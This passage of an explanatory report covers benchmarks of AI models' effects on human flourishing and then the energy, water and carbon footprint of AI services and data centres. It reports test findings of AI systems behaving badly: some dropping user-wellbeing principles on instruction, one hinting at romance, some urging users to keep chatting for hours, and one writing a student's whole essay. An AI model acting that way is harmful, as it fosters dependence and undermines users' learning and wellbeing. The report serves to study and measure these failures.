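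AI models judge the advice, each playing an expert in one dimension and answering 25 yes-or-no questions about it. Being concise earns 0.25 points, showing more compassion than a trained professional would earns 2, and matching at least 75% of the dimension's principles earns 5. Advice that promotes harmful behaviour loses 100 points, which reduces any score to zero. The judges also score advice on other dimensions they consider relevant, so advice about a pension can gain or lose points for what it says about family.

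Hilliard and colleagues multiply the points by 100/32.5 to get a score out of 100. However, the published weights add up to only 30.25, so a perfect answer would score 93. An answer that did everything except show exceptional compassion would score 87, below the 90 they treat as strong alignment with flourishing. They admit this threshold is "somewhat arbitrary".

To combine the scores they use a geometric mean, which multiplies *n* scores together and takes the *n*th root. Scores of 90, 90 and 30 have an ordinary (arithmetic) mean of 70, but their geometric mean is about 62:

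∛(90 × 90 × 30) ≈ 62.4

A model that scored 65 on all three would score lower than this one on the arithmetic mean but higher on the geometric mean. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other scores are. The argument for using it is that people need every part of a good life, so more money can't make up for having no friends. That is plausible for a person but less so for a set of test results, because a model's advice about savings gets no worse if it handles questions about prayer badly.

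None of the 28 models reached 90. OpenAI's o3 came first with 72, the average was 60, and the smallest Llama model came last with 44. Using a geometric mean made little difference to o3, whose arithmetic mean would have been 73. The choice of dimensions mattered more, since o3 scored 43 on faith and would have scored 78 overall without that dimension.

Faith is also the most debatable dimension. The benchmark builds on the work of Tyler VanderWeele, who directs Harvard's Human Flourishing Program. He regards religious community as a pathway to flourishing but not a principal component of it. Gloo's team added faith partly because the Barna Group, which studies religion, found that active churchgoers tend to flourish more. But if churchgoing helps by making people happier, healthier and less lonely, those gains already count under other dimensions. A separate score makes more sense if communion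 with God is good in itself, as many believers think, though others disagree.

Some of the exam questions are doubtful indicators too. GPT-4o mini scored 6% on multiple-choice questions about right and wrong, where guessing would have scored about 25%, but the judges gave it 85 for its advice on character. It probably had trouble with the format of the exam, so its low score is weak evidence of the moral quality of its advice.

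### HumaneBench

A chatbot that gives good advice by default may behave differently once a company instructs it to keep people talking. HumaneBench, from the US organisation Building Humane Technology, tests for this. Its eight principles are respect for users' attention, meaningful choices, enhancing people's abilities, dignity and safety, healthy relationships, long-term well-being, honesty, and equity. Rumage (2025) reports in *Are Chatbots Acting In Our Best Interest* that the developers gave 15 models 800 scenarios, such as a teenager asking whether to skip meals to lose weight. The developers tested each model under normal conditions, with instructions to follow the principles, and with instructions to disregard them.

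AI judges score each answer from −1 to 1, with human checks, and the overall score is an average. A model that scored 1 on seven principles and −1 on the eighth would therefore still get 0.75. A geometric mean can't fix this because it doesn't work with negative scores.

ForkLog's *GPT-5 passes human well-being test, Grok 4 fails* reports that all 15 models tested behaved acceptably by default. They improved by 16% on average when told to follow the test's principles, but ten became harmful when told to ignore them. Only four models did as well under those instructions as before: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5. Gemini 3, when told to ignore the principles, answered a question about whether it had feelings by hinting at a romantic "spark" with the user.

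These results matter most for companion apps, whose makers write the instructions that the model follows. They are weaker evidence about ordinary use, because the developers meant the bad instructions to simulate how a user might steer a model, and a lonely person doesn't usually begin by telling a chatbot to disregard human well-being. The finding on attention is more relevant to the bus driver, because it appeared without any bad instructions. Building Humane Technology's *Can AI Be Humane* reported that nearly all of the 14 models in an earlier round struggled to respect users' attention, and ForkLog describes models that encouraged users to continue after hours of chatting rather than suggesting a break.

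HumaneBench tests single responses, but one of its developers argues in *The measurement problem we can't ignore* that evaluators also need to track how a model's helpfulness changes over a relationship.

### ImpactBench

ImpactBench partly addresses this by testing conversations of up to six turns. It followed a two-day workshop, apparently the one in October 2025 where the MIT Media Lab gathered 80 experts to design tests of flourishing. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, drew on 26 benchmarks, including the two above, to list 809 behaviours. Of these, 460 are desirable, such as encouraging users to examine their own reasoning, and 349 are harmful, such as discouraging them from seeing other people. The behaviours cover three overlapping domains: psychological (such as learning and agency), physical (such as health,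 safety and money) and social (such as relationships and law).

For each behaviour, an AI model wrote three scenarios, each with a teenage and an adult version, which makes 4,854 conversations per tested model. Claude Sonnet 5 played the user, with instructions to provoke a failure. GPT-5.6 Luna read each transcript and judged whether the behaviour had occurred. A tested model passes a conversation if it shows a desirable behaviour or avoids a harmful one, and its score is the share of conversations it passes.

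The ten models showed the desirable behaviours in 68.7% of conversations and avoided the harmful ones in 53.1%. The table gives results for six of them. In the last column, each source benchmark has equal weight.

| Model | Desirable behaviour shown | Harmful behaviour avoided | Harmful behaviour avoided, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 75.1% | 68.4% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.9% | 66.3% | 58.5% |
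| Grok 4.6 | 70.5% | 64.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.0% | 63.6% | 59.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 68.5% | 49.9% | 48.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 59.2% | 29.8% | 25.8% |

Giving each benchmark equal weight moves Luna from second place to fourth on avoiding harm. Two of the 26 benchmarks, a test of risks to children and a Stanford list of harms, supply more than half of the harmful behaviours, so they dominate the unweighted score. Changing the weights hardly affects the gap between first and last, but it does change the order of the models just below the top.

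ImpactBench also has a public label with letter grades. Luna gets a B− overall but an F for promoting learning. The B− would badly mislead a parent choosing a homework helper. Under the minimum requirements that the AI Ethics Impact Group recommended for its own grades, the F would lower the overall grade.

The models as a group were weakest on learning. They showed the desirable behaviours in 46% of learning conversations and avoided the harmful ones in 16%. A simulated student facing a deadline asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis statement and an outline. The model first asked for the student's own ideas, but under pressure it wrote the whole essay and called it "ready to paste in". With teenage users, models were slightly better at avoiding harm overall but 27 percentage points less likely to suggest small steps for the user to try alone.

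Some of the failures depend on a contestable view of what is good for people. A simulated user torn between two jobs demanded a definite answer, and GPT-5.6 Terra said "Turn down this offer." ImpactBench counts this as a failure because the model made the decision for the user. A preference theorist might reply that the user got what they asked for. The Flourishing AI Benchmark awards a point for strongly encouraging users to act in line with the dimension being assessed, so it could reward the same answer. ImpactBench also treats some medical diagnoses as overstepping, but a patient who can't afford a doctor may prefer a chatbot's diagnosis to none.

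When the benchmark's AI judge assessed a sample of conversations three times each, it gave the same verdict every time for 82.5% of them. It agreed with the majority of outside experts in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. But the experts often disagreed with each other. Agreement between pairs of reviewers ranged from 44% to 73% on the four behaviours that several of them marked, and was lowest for guiding a learner step by step. People therefore find it hard to say what counts as a pass in the area where the models do worst. The experts thought the example conversations tested the behaviour properly in 20 of 33 assessments, and were unsure in ten of the others.

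Two of the tested models also helped run the evaluation, which is a possible conflict of interest. Luna was the judge and came second, and Claude Sonnet 5 played the user and came third on desirable behaviour. The expert review covered at most 162 of the 48,540 conversations, too few to rule out that the judge slightly favoured models like itself. On one of the 26 benchmarks, about intruding on users' plans, every model failed every test for harmful behaviour. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say this result needs an audit before anyone blames the models.

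They also warn that the failure rates don't measure how often these behaviours occur in ordinary use. Their reviewers found that the simulated user applied significant or extreme pressure in 71% of the conversations they rated. This may partly explain why models avoided the harmful behaviours adapted from HumaneBench only 34% of the time, although HumaneBench itself found its 15 models acceptable by default. The two tests also used different models and marking schemes.

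### Can a benchmark of well-being be neutral?

A model's score for supporting human flourishing can depend heavily on the standard used to mark its answers. For Gloo's study *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing*, Skytland, Parsons and colleagues (2026) put the same 807 questions to 20 models and had AI judges mark the answers by two standards, the general account of flourishing and a Christian account. The team based the Christian account on the Nicene Creed and kept it clear of disputes between denominations. The average score was 78 on the general standard and 61 on the Christian one. The gap was largest for faith (79 and 48) and smallest for health (80 and 75).

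One question came from someone struggling to forgive a close friend. A typical answer recommended keeping a journal, seeing a therapist and letting go of resentment for one's own healing. It did well on the general standard but poorly on the Christian one, because it presented forgiveness as a way of coping rather than a moral obligation. An answer that cited the Bible and suggested praying and talking to a pastor did better on the Christian standard.

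Skytland and colleagues conclude that AI models are not neutral between worldviews. They say the models default to "Procedural Secularism", which avoids religious commitments and puts individual autonomy and subjective well-being first. The lower scores are weak evidence for this, because any answer without Christian reasoning will score lower under a scheme that rewards it. Scores would probably drop under a Buddhist or utilitarian scheme too. To show that models are further from Christianity than from other worldviews, the team would need to run those comparisons, which it proposes as future work. It also hasn't tested whether telling the model to answer from a Christian perspective would close the gap.

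The change in the ranking is more informative. Two versions of Grok tied for first on the general standard with 85 points but tied for eighth on the Christian one. A Qwen model that scored 83 on the general standard came first on the Christian one with 70. So which model best supports flourishing depends on the account of flourishing used.

Scores depend on the questions as well as the standard. Before this comparison, the team had cut the original question set by a third and included more requests for advice. The five models tested on both the 2025 and the later version of the general benchmark scored 12 to 15 points higher on the later one. In 2025, the top model had scored 12 points above the average model.

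The benchmarks' makers mostly accept that their benchmarks aren't neutral. Skytland and colleagues describe neutrality as itself a position. They don't claim that the Christian account is universally valid, and they invite people from other traditions to build their own versions. Andalib Samandari, who helped to develop HumaneBench, told Rumage that its principles are "our view on what being humane means" and that other cultures may want something different. The ImpactBench team publishes the result for every behaviour so that users can decide what matters to them. This helps someone who cares more about learning than about privacy, but it is less useful to someone who wants a chatbot to give definite advice, because ImpactBench counts that as a failure.

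A benchmark can still be more or less neutral. When results barely change between standards, as with health, they probably rest on values that people of different outlooks share. Test designers could also state each simulated user's values and judge by those values whether the answer helps, so that a Christian and an atheist with the same question would need different answers. But the benchmark would then assume the preference theory and its weaknesses. If the bus driver said he only wanted someone to chat to, a chatbot would get full marks for chatting with him even if it kept him at home every Thursday.

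### What happens to the people who use AI

None of these benchmarks measures how a user's life goes. Hilliard and colleagues state that a study would have to follow people over time to find out whether they flourish on a model's advice, and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues call the behaviours in their benchmark "proxies" for human impact. It is not yet known whether higher scores predict better lives.

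There is little research of that kind. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) reviews 1,291 studies, 768 on well-being and the rest on the environment. Of the well-being studies, 54% were conceptual, 28% quantitative and 18% qualitative. The most common subjects were social cohesion, inequality and employment. Very few studies looked at how people feel about their own lives (subjective well-being) or at effects on thinking skills.

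Of the well-being studies, 44% presented AI's effects as positive and 46% as negative. The balance varied by subject, with 55% of studies on income positive and 57% of those on inequality negative. These figures count what researchers expect or report, so they don't measure how large the effects are. Of the studies on health, 51% were positive, but 66% were conceptual, so much of that optimism rests on argument. The searches covered work up to the end of 2024, so they missed several important trials that came out later.

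The best-known of these studies is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025), by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) with a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

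The first version of the paper reported small differences between the groups. Voice seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, for instance, though the advantage faded among heavy users. A later version found no significant effects of the assigned conditions. The clearest pattern was that people who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end. But the researchers didn't assign the amount of use at random, so loneliness may have led people to chat more. Every group used ChatGPT, so the trial also can't show whether people would have been better off without it. The bus driver's two hours a day far exceed the trial's average of between five and six minutes.

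Other trials did include people who received no help from AI. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Heinz and colleagues studied 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders. They gave about half of them access to Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, and put the rest on a waiting list. After four weeks, depression scores had fallen by 6.1 points on a 27-point scale among users and by 2.6 points among those waiting. That is a large benefit, though part of it may come from the attention and hope that any treatment brings. Staff also monitored the conversations, which companies rarely do for ordinary chatbots.

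Advice from a general-purpose model had less effect. *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being* (Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 2,302 people in the UK. Some talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, while a comparison group talked to it about lighter topics such as hobbies. Three-quarters of those who got advice later said they had followed it, and automated checks showed that the advice was rarely unsafe. But two to three weeks after the conversations, they reported no greater well-being than the comparison group. These conversations would probably have scored well on a benchmark. A single conversation may be too little to change how someone's life is going, but Kirk and colleagues (2025) found no clear benefit to psychological or social health from a month of regular use in another set of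 trials with 3,532 people, even though some users showed signs of attachment to the AI.

There is evidence that a chatbot behaviour tested by benchmarks affects how well people learn. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some with a version that gave hints written with teachers' help, and some with only their books. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, but in a later exam without AI, those students did 17% worse than the book group. The hint-giving version raised practice scores by 127%, and its students did about as well as the book group in the exam. A researcher who measured only practice scores would have concluded that both chatbots helped. The difference between the two versions is much like the difference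 between failing and passing ImpactBench's tests of learning.

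## How can the sustainability of AI be measured?

A chatbot that improved its users' lives could still harm other people, including future generations, through the electricity, water and metals it uses. Researchers call this concern the sustainability of AI. They distinguish it from AI for sustainability, which means using AI for environmental goals such as tracking deforestation or designing buildings that waste less energy.

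AI for sustainability has attracted far more research than the sustainability of AI, which makes the literature look optimistic. Luna Carmeno and colleagues reviewed studies of AI's effects on well-being and the environment, and found that 82% of the 523 environmental studies presented the effects as positive. But 58% of the studies examined particular applications, often ones that engineers had designed to help the environment. The reviewers found no study that explicitly assessed whether AI strengthens high-emission industries, although oil companies can use it to speed up exploration.

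*The ethics in sustainable AI* (Kudina, van Uffelen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 92 papers on AI's own environmental impact, found through a search in March 2024. All 92 discuss energy use and emissions, but only 22 discuss materials such as rare metals or electronic waste, and only five mention water. Thirty-eight deal only with training, the process of building a model from data, and two only with the model's use afterwards. This emphasis on training is odd for popular chatbots, since some estimates put the emissions from answering users at ten times those from training.

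Sustainability also has social and economic sides. A company could run its AI entirely on solar power and still pay the people who label its data too little to live on (a social failing), or prevent customers from switching to a competitor (an economic one).

### The SCAIS framework

SCAIS (Sustainability Criteria and Indicators for Artificial Intelligence Systems) is one of the broadest attempts to cover all of this. *Broadening the perspective for sustainable AI* (Rohde, Wagner and colleagues, 2023) sets out its 19 criteria and 67 indicators. The team read 112 academic papers and eight existing assessment tools, including the AI Ethics Impact Group's label, and grouped the problems these sources described into criteria. It took most indicators from the same material, but found few for economic effects and had to develop its own. It also added governance as a fourth dimension after noticing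 how many problems depended on how organisations manage AI development.

| Dimension | Criteria | Indicators | Examples of indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 6 | 11 | A code of conduct for AI; a way to report errors and unfair decisions |
| Social | 6 | 23 | Number of parameters in the model; users' control over their data; team diversity |
| Environmental | 4 | 22 | CO2 footprint; use of pre-trained models; share of hardware recycled |
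| Economic | 3 | 11 | Access to code; support for small companies and charities; fair wages |

On a strict reading, only six of the 67 indicators are numerical: the model's parameter count, its CO2 footprint, its CO2 efficiency, the efficiency of the data centre, and the rates at which hardware is recycled and reused. Several others, such as fair wages or team diversity, could yield numbers once someone defined them. Most of the rest are yes-or-no questions about whether an organisation does something, such as monitoring risks or naming a contact person for ethical questions.

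The criterion on energy consumption has seven indicators, which cover good practices such as choosing simpler models, compressing them and measuring their efficiency. None of them measures how much energy the system consumes. A company could meet all seven, attract ten times as many users and use far more electricity than before. Yes-or-no indicators are still useful, because a small firm that rents its AI from a cloud provider may be unable to find out how many kilowatt-hours it uses, but it can say whether it chose a certified data centre.

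Rohde and colleagues turned the indicators that organisations can control into a questionnaire and tested it with four AI developers. AlgorithmWatch's *How Sustainable Is My AI?* (2023) describes a version with 13 criteria and over 40 indicators, which marks the answers in traffic-light colours. The four developers took part on condition that nobody published their data, so there is no public evidence of how real systems score. The framework also predates the chatbot boom, as its literature review covered papers from 2019 to 2021. It focuses on supervised machine learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples.

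### From one query to a day's footprint

An AI service's environmental footprint can be calculated by adding the data centre's overhead to the energy used for one query, then working out the resulting emissions and water use. The most detailed public figures come from Google. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median text prompt to the Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) in May 2025, about as much as nine seconds of television. The table applies the paper's figures to a hypothetical service that answers 10 million queries a day.

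| Item | One query | 10 million queries |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 0.14 Wh | 1.4 MWh |
| Ordinary processors and memory | 0.06 Wh | 0.6 MWh |
| Machines on standby | 0.02 Wh | 0.2 MWh |
| Cooling and other overhead | 0.02 Wh | 0.2 MWh |
| **Total electricity** | **0.24 Wh** | **2.4 MWh** |
| CO2 from electricity at 400 g/kWh | 0.096 g | 0.96 tonnes |
| CO2 from electricity at 50 g/kWh | 0.012 g | 0.12 tonnes |
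| CO2 from hardware manufacture and direct emissions | 0.010 g | 0.10 tonnes |
| Water for cooling | 0.26 mL | 2,600 litres |

The usual measure of overhead is power usage effectiveness (PUE), a data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computers use. Google's average is 1.09, so overhead adds 9% to the computers' electricity use. The 0.24 Wh figure already includes overhead such as cooling, so multiplying it by 1.09 would count that overhead twice.

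The service's emissions depend mostly on where its electricity comes from. A grid that burns a lot of gas or coal might emit 400 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, and one that runs mainly on hydropower or nuclear energy might emit 50. Hardware accounts for about a tenth of the total on the dirtier grid but almost half on the cleaner one, so a developer using the cleaner grid should focus much more on how long it keeps its chips.

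Companies can also choose between two carbon figures for the same electricity. In 2024, the grids that supplied Google's data centres emitted an average of 345 grams per kilowatt-hour, the location-based figure. Subtracting the clean energy that Google had bought gives the market-based figure of 94 grams. The imaginary service would emit 0.83 tonnes a day by the location-based method and 0.23 by the market-based one. Elsworth and colleagues use market-based figures throughout. Readers need both figures because the market-based one gives Google credit for buying clean power, even though some of that power may come from wind farms that would have been built anyway, or may be generated at hours when the data centre doesn't need it.

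Google estimates water use per prompt by multiplying the electricity its machines use, excluding overhead, by 1.15 litres per kilowatt-hour, the average that its data centres evaporate. This gives the "five drops" per prompt that many newspapers quoted. Mukherjee (2026), in *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops*, points out that the figure leaves out the water power plants use to generate the electricity, and researchers say including it would make the figure far higher.

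Google's 0.24 Wh also leaves out training, the networks that carry the prompt to Google and the user's phone or laptop, but it covers more than most earlier measurements. When Elsworth and colleagues counted only the AI chips, in the most efficient tenth of data centres, they got 0.10 Wh.

A more serious problem is that 0.24 Wh is a median, and multiplying a median by the number of queries doesn't give the total. The team ranked Gemini's models by average energy per prompt and took the figure for the model that served the median prompt. It chose the median because a few very demanding prompts would distort the average. That makes sense for describing a typical user, but a total has to include the electricity those demanding prompts use. The 2.4 MWh in the table is therefore right only if the service's average is also 0.24 Wh.

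Luna Carmeno and colleagues used Microsoft's Copilot to help extract data from roughly 390 studies, and estimated that this emitted 39 kg of CO2. That is about 100 grams per study, or as much as some 3,000 median Gemini prompts by Google's estimate. Part of the difference between the two estimates must come from different methods and assumptions, but processing a research paper also takes far more computing than answering a typical chatbot question.

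### Disclosures and energy ratings

Other companies' figures are hard to compare with Google's. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in June 2025 that an average ChatGPT query used 0.34 Wh, but did not explain what he had counted. The French company Mistral published a life-cycle assessment in which one 400-token answer (about a page of text) emitted 1.14 grams of CO2 and used 45 mL of water. That is nearly 40 times Google's figure for emissions and over 170 times its figure for water, but the two companies included different things in their totals, so these ratios do not show how much dirtier Mistral's model is. Even when two methods were used to measure the same open model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, the results differed sixfold.

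By late 2026 there was still no official way to compare the energy use of the best-known models. Heatmap News' *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026) reports that no AI company has published how its models compare with one another in energy use. Outsiders can measure open models, whose files anyone can download. The AI Energy Score measures these models and gives them star ratings. It runs every model on the same type of chip, one prompt at a time. This makes the comparison fair but unrealistic, because a busy service saves energy by processing many prompts together.

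Outsiders have to estimate the energy use of closed models such as GPT and Claude. In September 2026, the Sustainable AI Group, a research and advisory company, released CLEER, a method for doing this. Its researchers measured more than 20 open models in over 2,400 test runs, matched each closed model to the open ones that performed most like it, and inferred its energy use from theirs. They estimate that energy use for the same task can vary more than 30-fold between models. The most capable models used nearly four times as much energy on average as the lightweight ones. Price is only a rough guide to energy use, because the cheaper model used more energy in about one comparison in five.

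CLEER also shows how far a median can understate average energy use. A typical agentic session, in which a model carries out a task in many steps, used 27 times as much energy as a typical chat. If one session in ten were agentic and the rest were chats, the average session would use 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 27 = 3.6 times as much energy as a chat, but the median session would still be a chat.

These are estimates, and the group says it hopes developers will correct them by publishing measurements. The results for Gemini start from Google's own disclosure, so they aren't an independent check on the 0.24 Wh figure. The comparisons also give every model the same number of tokens to process, which makes models that write long answers look better than they should.

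The Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* has a wide boundary that includes servers, idle capacity, cooling, and the emissions from making hardware and building data centres, though not yet water. But its default settings are pessimistic, with a PUE of 1.45 and electricity from gas generators at 640 grams per kilowatt-hour. Google's machines use about 0.22 Wh per median prompt before overhead. With CLEER's defaults, the electricity for 10 million such prompts a day would cause 2.0 tonnes of emissions, nine times the 0.23 tonnes under Google's assumptions. Both calculations are correct, but they use different assumptions for the same prompts and machines.

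The European Commission will rate data centres instead of models. It adopted a rating scheme on 21 September 2026, subject to two months of scrutiny by the European Parliament and Council. CircleID's *EU Sets Sustainability Labels for Larger Data Centers* reports that facilities with at least 500 kW of computing equipment will get a grade from A to G for PUE and another for water usage effectiveness (WUE), the litres of water used per kilowatt-hour. The first labels are due by August 2027.

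| | Grade A | Grade G | Google's global average |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUE | 1.15 or lower | Above 1.9 | 1.09 |
| WUE (litres per kWh) | 0.1 or lower | Above 1.0 | 1.15 |

If the Commission counts water as Google does, a data centre that matched Google's averages would get the best grade for energy and the worst for water. The two results are connected, because evaporating water cools machines without using much electricity. Microsoft lobbied for a more lenient water scale, from 0.3 to 2.0, arguing that climate and geography affect the result. Peters (2026), in *EU’s First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities*, makes a similar objection for an industry association. They are right that location matters, since a litre of water matters much less in rainy Ireland than in southern Spain. But that is a reason to judge water use against local supply, which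 a more lenient scale for everyone would not do. The Commission will publish an explanation with each label that covers climate and water stress, and it intends the grades mainly for comparisons within a region.

PUE can get worse even when a data centre uses less electricity. Suppose a data centre's computers use 100 units of electricity and its overhead is 15, which gives a PUE of 1.15 and an A. If the operator installs better chips that need only 80 units, and the overhead stays at 15, the PUE rises to 1.19. The data centre loses its A although it now uses 17% less electricity. PUE also doesn't measure whether the computers do anything useful.

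The labels impose no limits, but the Commission plans to propose minimum standards for data centres in the second quarter of 2027, according to ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026). The EU's AI Act has separate energy duties for AI models.

### Why efficiency may not reduce the total

A developer can halve the energy per query and still use more energy overall:

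total energy = energy per query × number of queries

If the imaginary service cut its energy per query from 0.24 to 0.12 Wh while its use grew from 10 million to 30 million queries a day, its daily energy use would rise from 2.4 to 3.6 MWh, a 50% increase. If a report gave only the energy per query, readers would see the improvement in efficiency but not the increase in total energy use.

Data centres' electricity use is rising even as some AI prompts take less energy. Elsworth and colleagues report that the energy used by the median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025. But Joule Post's *How Much Energy Does an AI Data Center Use?* (2026), citing the research firm Gartner, puts the electricity use of the world's data centres at 565 terawatt-hours in 2026, up 26% in a year. Servers built for AI account for 175 of those, up from 95. The Sustainable AI Group found no meaningful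 relationship between a model's release date and its energy use, possibly because developers put their efficiency gains into larger and more capable models. Google's per-prompt figure would also fall if the company moved most of its users to a smaller model.

In economics, a rebound effect occurs when efficiency makes something cheaper and people therefore use more of it. A rise in total energy use doesn't prove that this has happened. If the service's use tripled only because queries had become cheaper, the improvement raised its consumption from 2.4 to 3.6 MWh. If use would have tripled anyway, the service would have consumed 7.2 MWh without the improvement, which therefore saved 3.6 MWh. To determine which happened, researchers need to know how many queries people would have made at the old price. Hardly any have tried to find out. Only 11% of the environmental studies in Luna Carmeno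 and colleagues' review dealt with systemic effects of any kind, and most of those were conceptual.

### Indirect effects

The term "systemic" comes from a classification of AI's effects on greenhouse gas emissions that Lynn Kaack and colleagues published in 2022. Computing-related effects come from making and running computing hardware. Application-level effects are the immediate results of a particular use. Systemic effects follow from wider changes in how people and institutions behave. Luna Carmeno and colleagues extended the classification to water, materials, land, biodiversity, other pollution and human well-being.

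| Level | Environment | Well-being |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Mining, cooling water, electronic waste | Low pay for people who label data |
| Application | A farm's use of water and pesticides | The farmer's income, food security |
| Systemic | Self-driving cars entrench travel by private car | A few companies gain more power |

Suppose a delivery company plans its routes with AI (the figures are invented). The computing emits 5 tonnes of CO2 a year. Better routes cut fuel use per parcel by 10%, which would reduce the vans' annual emissions from 1,000 tonnes to 900 if the number of parcels stayed the same. A study that stopped there would report a saving 20 times as large as the emissions from computing. But the company also lowers its prices, and customers order more. If the number of parcels rises by about 11%, the vans emit as much as before, and the company's total emissions are 5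 tonnes higher because of the computing.

Researchers' conclusions vary with the level they study. In Luna Carmeno and colleagues' review, 92% of the application-level studies were positive about AI's environmental effects, compared with 69% of the studies on computing and 53% of those on systemic effects, partly because researchers tend to pick applications built to save energy. Anyone who claims that an AI system is good for the climate should estimate its effects at all three levels, even if the systemic estimate is only a range. The biggest gap in the well-being studies is that only 1% looked at the people who mine the metals, label the data or live near the data centres.

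### Balance the dimensions, or put the environment first?

Even complete measurements wouldn't resolve conflicts between the environmental, social and economic dimensions. Rohde and colleagues give the example of moving software from a company's own computers to a large cloud provider, which often saves energy but strengthens the few firms that dominate the cloud market. They leave the choice of which criteria should have priority to "societal negotiation".

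On one view, a gain in one of the three dimensions can make up for a loss in another. The economist Robert Solow defended a version of this, arguing that we owe future generations the ability to live as well as we do, but not any particular forest or mine. On the rival view, the environment sets a limit within which the economy has to operate. Herman Daly, another economist, argued that people can't replace nature with machines because the machines depend on it, just as a fishing boat is useless without fish. AlgorithmWatch's *SustAIn*, the project behind SCAIS, is closer to Daly's view. It describes society and the economy as "tied to the protection of planetary boundaries", which are estimates of how much disturbance the Earth can absorb. But SCAIS doesn't set such a limit, because it has no indicator that a system must pass.

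Neither view depends on nature having moral standing of its own, because people need water and a stable climate whatever else matters.

Local governments already have to decide whether to allow new data centres. Seven in ten Americans oppose the construction of data centres in their area, and Minneapolis, Denver and Seattle have temporarily restricted it (Fowler, Almatov and Fein, *Vals Environmental Impacts Report*, 2026). Suppose a company wants to build a data centre in a dry district, where it would create 150 permanent jobs. The computers would use a constant 100 MW, or 2.4 million kWh a day. At one litre per kilowatt-hour, the data centre would evaporate 2.4 million litres of water a day. In a dry summer, the local river can spare only 2 million litres a day without harming farms, households and fish.

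A council that balances the dimensions would compare the jobs and taxes with the damage from a shortage of 400,000 litres a day for a few weeks a year. It might approve the data centre and use some of the taxes to compensate farmers. To do this well, it would need to know how many jobs would go to local people, how long they would last and what the lost harvests are worth. A council that treats the river as a limit would reject the plan however many jobs it brought, and would only need to know how much water the river can spare.

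The company could then offer to cool its machines with air. That might cut its water use to 0.1 litres per kilowatt-hour, or 240,000 litres a day, well within the limit. But if air cooling raised the PUE from 1.1 to 1.2, the data centre would need another 240 MWh of electricity a day, which at 400 grams per kilowatt-hour would emit 96 tonnes of CO2. The council can't choose between saving water and avoiding emissions just by giving priority to the environment. It would have to insist on clean electricity as well, ask for a smaller data centre, or weigh water use against emissions after all.

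The limit has an advantage when there are many projects. A council that weighs each data centre separately could approve ten in a row, each with benefits that seem to justify using a little more water, and dry up the river. But somebody has to decide how much water the fish need, and a council that sets the limit too low will turn away jobs for little benefit. A refusal may also send the data centre to a place with a dirtier grid.

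The case for limiting a data centre's water use seems strong to me, because scientists can estimate how much water can safely be taken from a river, and the people who run out of water are often not the ones who get the jobs. The case for limiting a single data centre's carbon emissions is weaker. A tonne of CO2 does the same damage wherever it comes from, so it makes more sense to cap total emissions and let companies compete for shares. Luna Carmeno and colleagues suggest caps on emissions and resources for AI infrastructure, which would also deal with rebound effects, since more queries could not push the total above the cap.

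Either council would need the data centre's total water use in the driest weeks, which the EU's water grade doesn't provide. A site ten times as large that used 0.1 litres per kilowatt-hour would get an A but evaporate the same 2.4 million litres a day.

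## How can one judge whether an AI project serves the public interest?

Many AI projects use electricity and water for purposes that their owners call good, such as tracking endangered animals, detecting fraud or helping citizens to debate. Judging such a project takes evidence that the public shares its aim and that the project achieves it, and both kinds of evidence are often missing. *Can AI strengthen democracy?* (2026), from the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin, presents a list of 98 AI projects whose owners say they serve democracy. HIIG warns that the list records claims and that there is little evidence for or against them. It was hard to tell from the websites what the projects had achieved, or even which were still running.

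### Seven factors and 169 targets

Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2020), in *How to Design AI for Social Good*, defined AI for social good largely by its results, as AI that prevents, reduces or solves problems that harm human life or nature, or that enables socially preferable or environmentally sustainable developments. They studied 27 successful and failed projects and derived seven factors for designers to consider: testing in stages, protection against people who manipulate the data, interventions suited to the people who receive them, explanations suited to those people, privacy and consent, fairness in context, and freedom for people to decide what things mean to them.

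Testing in stages helps developers catch wrong assumptions. One team's software for planning patrols against poachers assumed fairly flat ground, so its "optimal" routes were wrong until field tests exposed the mistake. But Floridi and colleagues say their seven factors are not a checklist and can't guarantee a good outcome. They also consider it "needlessly reductive" to sort projects into those that are for social good and those that aren't. A developer could consider all seven factors carefully and still not know whether the project had helped anyone.

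Many projects instead point to the UN's 17 Sustainable Development Goals, which have 169 targets for 2030. For *The role of artificial intelligence in achieving the Sustainable Development Goals*, Vinuesa, Azizpour and colleagues (2020) asked experts to search for published evidence that AI could help or hinder each target. They found evidence that it could help with 134 targets and hinder 59. These add up to 193, so at least 24 targets are in both groups. The team then gave less weight to evidence that was poorly suited to the target.

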